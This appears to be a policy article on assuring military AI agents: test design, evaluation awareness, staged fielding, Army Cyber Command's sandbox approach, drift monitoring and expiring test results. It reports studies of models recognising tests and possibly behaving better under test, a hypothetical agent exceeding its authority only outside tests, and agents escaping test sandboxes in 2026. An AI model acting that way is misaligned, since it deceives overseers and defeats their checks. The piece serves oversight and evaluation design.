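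A Pentagon intelligence security official who was not directly involved in Agent Network told Washington Technology that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge. The official thought governing all of them would be nearly impossible. This is a serious problem because the department is encouraging its staff to build their own agents, and it cannot retest agents it has lost track of.

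The department could publish the error rates from a useful trial while keeping the intelligence classified. Testers could take a week of recorded intelligence, mark 50 developments that a commander needed to know about, and run the agents on it 20 times. They would count how many of those developments the agents reported and how many false ones they added, and measure how much the results varied between runs. Officers would then work with the output at realistic speed.

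### Can a model recognise a simulation?

These methods assume that an agent behaves in a test as it would on operations. A language model may pick up signs that it is being tested and behave differently. It may have learned during training to respond more cautiously to material that looks like a test, which does not require consciousness or a wish to deceive.

Laboratory studies provide fairly good evidence that models can recognise tests when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) had 12 models judge whether records of AI conversations and tasks came from evaluations or real use. The four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing. Given one record of each kind, they would rate the evaluation as more test-like about 80 per cent of the time. But sorting records on request is different from noticing a test while doing other work, and a model that notices may not change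 its behaviour.

Britain's AI Security Institute therefore asks models to tell evaluations from real use, and also searches their reasoning and answers for unprompted remarks about being tested (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). The developer of a model called Beam compared how often the model mentioned tests in safety evaluations and in ordinary use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found similar rates except in an evaluation of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. It cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

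The evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is less direct. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, trained models not to act covertly. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), covert behaviour fell, but the models also became more aware of their situation. So some of the improvement may have come from recognising tests. The paper proposes an audit that would limit a safety claim to the conditions the evidence covers, instead of giving the model a general score.

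None of these measurements comes from a military system in a military simulator, but there are reasons to expect the same problem there. According to the British case study, models could reasonably suspect a test whenever they meet a high-stakes task that they don't yet perform in real use. Planning an air campaign is such a task for most models. Armed forces also usually label exercise messages so that nobody mistakes them for real orders, and an agent can tell from those labels that it is in an exercise.

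The effect on a score could be large. If an agent recognised 80 per cent of simulated runs as tests and behaved perfectly in them, but exceeded its authority in 5 per cent of the rest, the test would show violations in 1 per cent of runs. On operations, if the agent never suspected a test, the rate would be 5 per cent. Conversely, an agent that had spent months in simulators might mistake a real crisis for another exercise and recommend something drastic.

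Testers can check whether signs of an exercise change an agent's behavior by running the same scenario twice, once with obvious signs and once with as few as possible. If the agent behaves differently, they should not use its score from the first run to predict its performance in operations. If it behaves the same, that offers some reassurance, but the second run may still contain clues the testers missed. Running the agent on live data without letting it act removes most of those clues.

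### Fielding in stages

Testing on live data is also the natural first stage of a gradual introduction. For a month, the headquarters agent could produce recommendations that the staff don't see, while analysts compare them with what the staff did. It could then advise officers, later task the drone with an officer's approval, and perhaps finally task it without approval within a small area. The brigade would set the standard for reaching each stage in advance, because a tool is hard to restrict once people depend on it.

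US Army Cyber Command has used a version of this approach since April 2026. Its Task Force Lexington trained agents for jobs such as data engineering and had them work in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, before letting them into the Army's part of the military network. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* quotes the commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, as saying that the Army treats each agent like a new human operator and plans to reduce the restrictions step by step. A force must also secure the sandbox, because some agents from leading laboratories escaped their test environments and got into real systems during evaluations in 2026.

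*US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that a board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. In October, people were still overseeing all the agents' work. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) adds that humans check the work daily and retrain agents when necessary. Eubank said that no agent had yet strayed, but he did not say how many actions were checked or how often the agents made ordinary mistakes.

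Daily checks will become difficult if the agents are as fast as he claims. He said an agent could complete in two days what took an analytics support officer six months, or roughly 125 working days. Even if checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work by hand, one person would need more than 12 working days to check two days' output. The command will have to use many checkers or examine only a sample, in which case the choice of sample matters a great deal.

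Comparing an agent to a new human operator encourages caution, but it can mislead the board when it decides whether to give the agent more autonomy. An operator who has done a job well for six months will probably do it well next month, but an agent's record is less informative if engineers retrained it last week. The board should count only the current version's work, or at least test the new version on the tasks that qualified the old one for more autonomy.

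### Monitoring after fielding

Monitoring can reveal that an agent has changed, even when nobody knows whether its answers are right. Headquarters staff may never learn whether a column was really on the road, but they can see that the agent has stopped consulting one of its sources. Engineers can also keep a frozen copy of the version that passed the test, periodically give it and the fielded agent the same inputs, and compare what they do. If the software is identical, any difference probably comes from what the fielded agent has accumulated in memory.

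Slow change is the hardest to detect. Suppose an agent's accuracy falls one percentage point a week, and the monitor raises an alarm only when accuracy drops three points from the previous week. After 12 weeks, accuracy has fallen 12 points without an alarm. Comparing each week with the original test would have triggered the alarm in the third week.

Detailed logs can show engineers which memories and tools an agent used before a mistake, but not which of them caused it. To find the cause, engineers can replay the run with one memory removed. This requires the agent to record the source of each memory when storing it, and Richard and colleagues think few systems in service do so.

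### Test results that expire

If an agent keeps changing, its test result should have an expiry date. Richard and colleagues propose defined expiry conditions and a named owner for any remaining uncertainty. For the headquarters agent, the result might lapse after 90 days, or sooner if the supplier replaced the model, someone connected a new data source, the brigade moved to a different region or monitoring detected a marked change in behaviour.

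Not every change should require a complete retest. Medical regulators let manufacturers agree in advance on a limited range of modifications, and Richard and colleagues suggest borrowing the idea. Replacing the agent's language model would invalidate nearly all its test results. Most would still hold after a change to the map display, though testers might need to check that officers can still read it.

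The rule has to allow for the time testing takes. If a unit replaced its model every month to keep up with the Pentagon's 30-day target for new frontier models, and a full test with officers took six weeks, the agent in use would never have a valid test result. The unit could skip some versions, or use each new one only for low-risk work until its tests were finished.

Switching the agent off as soon as a result expires could also be dangerous if the staff have forgotten how to work without it. Moving the agent back one stage would usually be safer, for example from tasking the drone to advising an officer who tasks it. Units would need to practise that change before having to make it in battle.

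Someone also needs the authority to enforce the date. Kane and Chaudhry note that the June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI made assurance one of its four pillars but did not assign it a responsible office or any funding. Unless the Pentagon names and funds such an office, the decision to withdraw an agent whose test result has expired will probably fall to the commander who relies on it.
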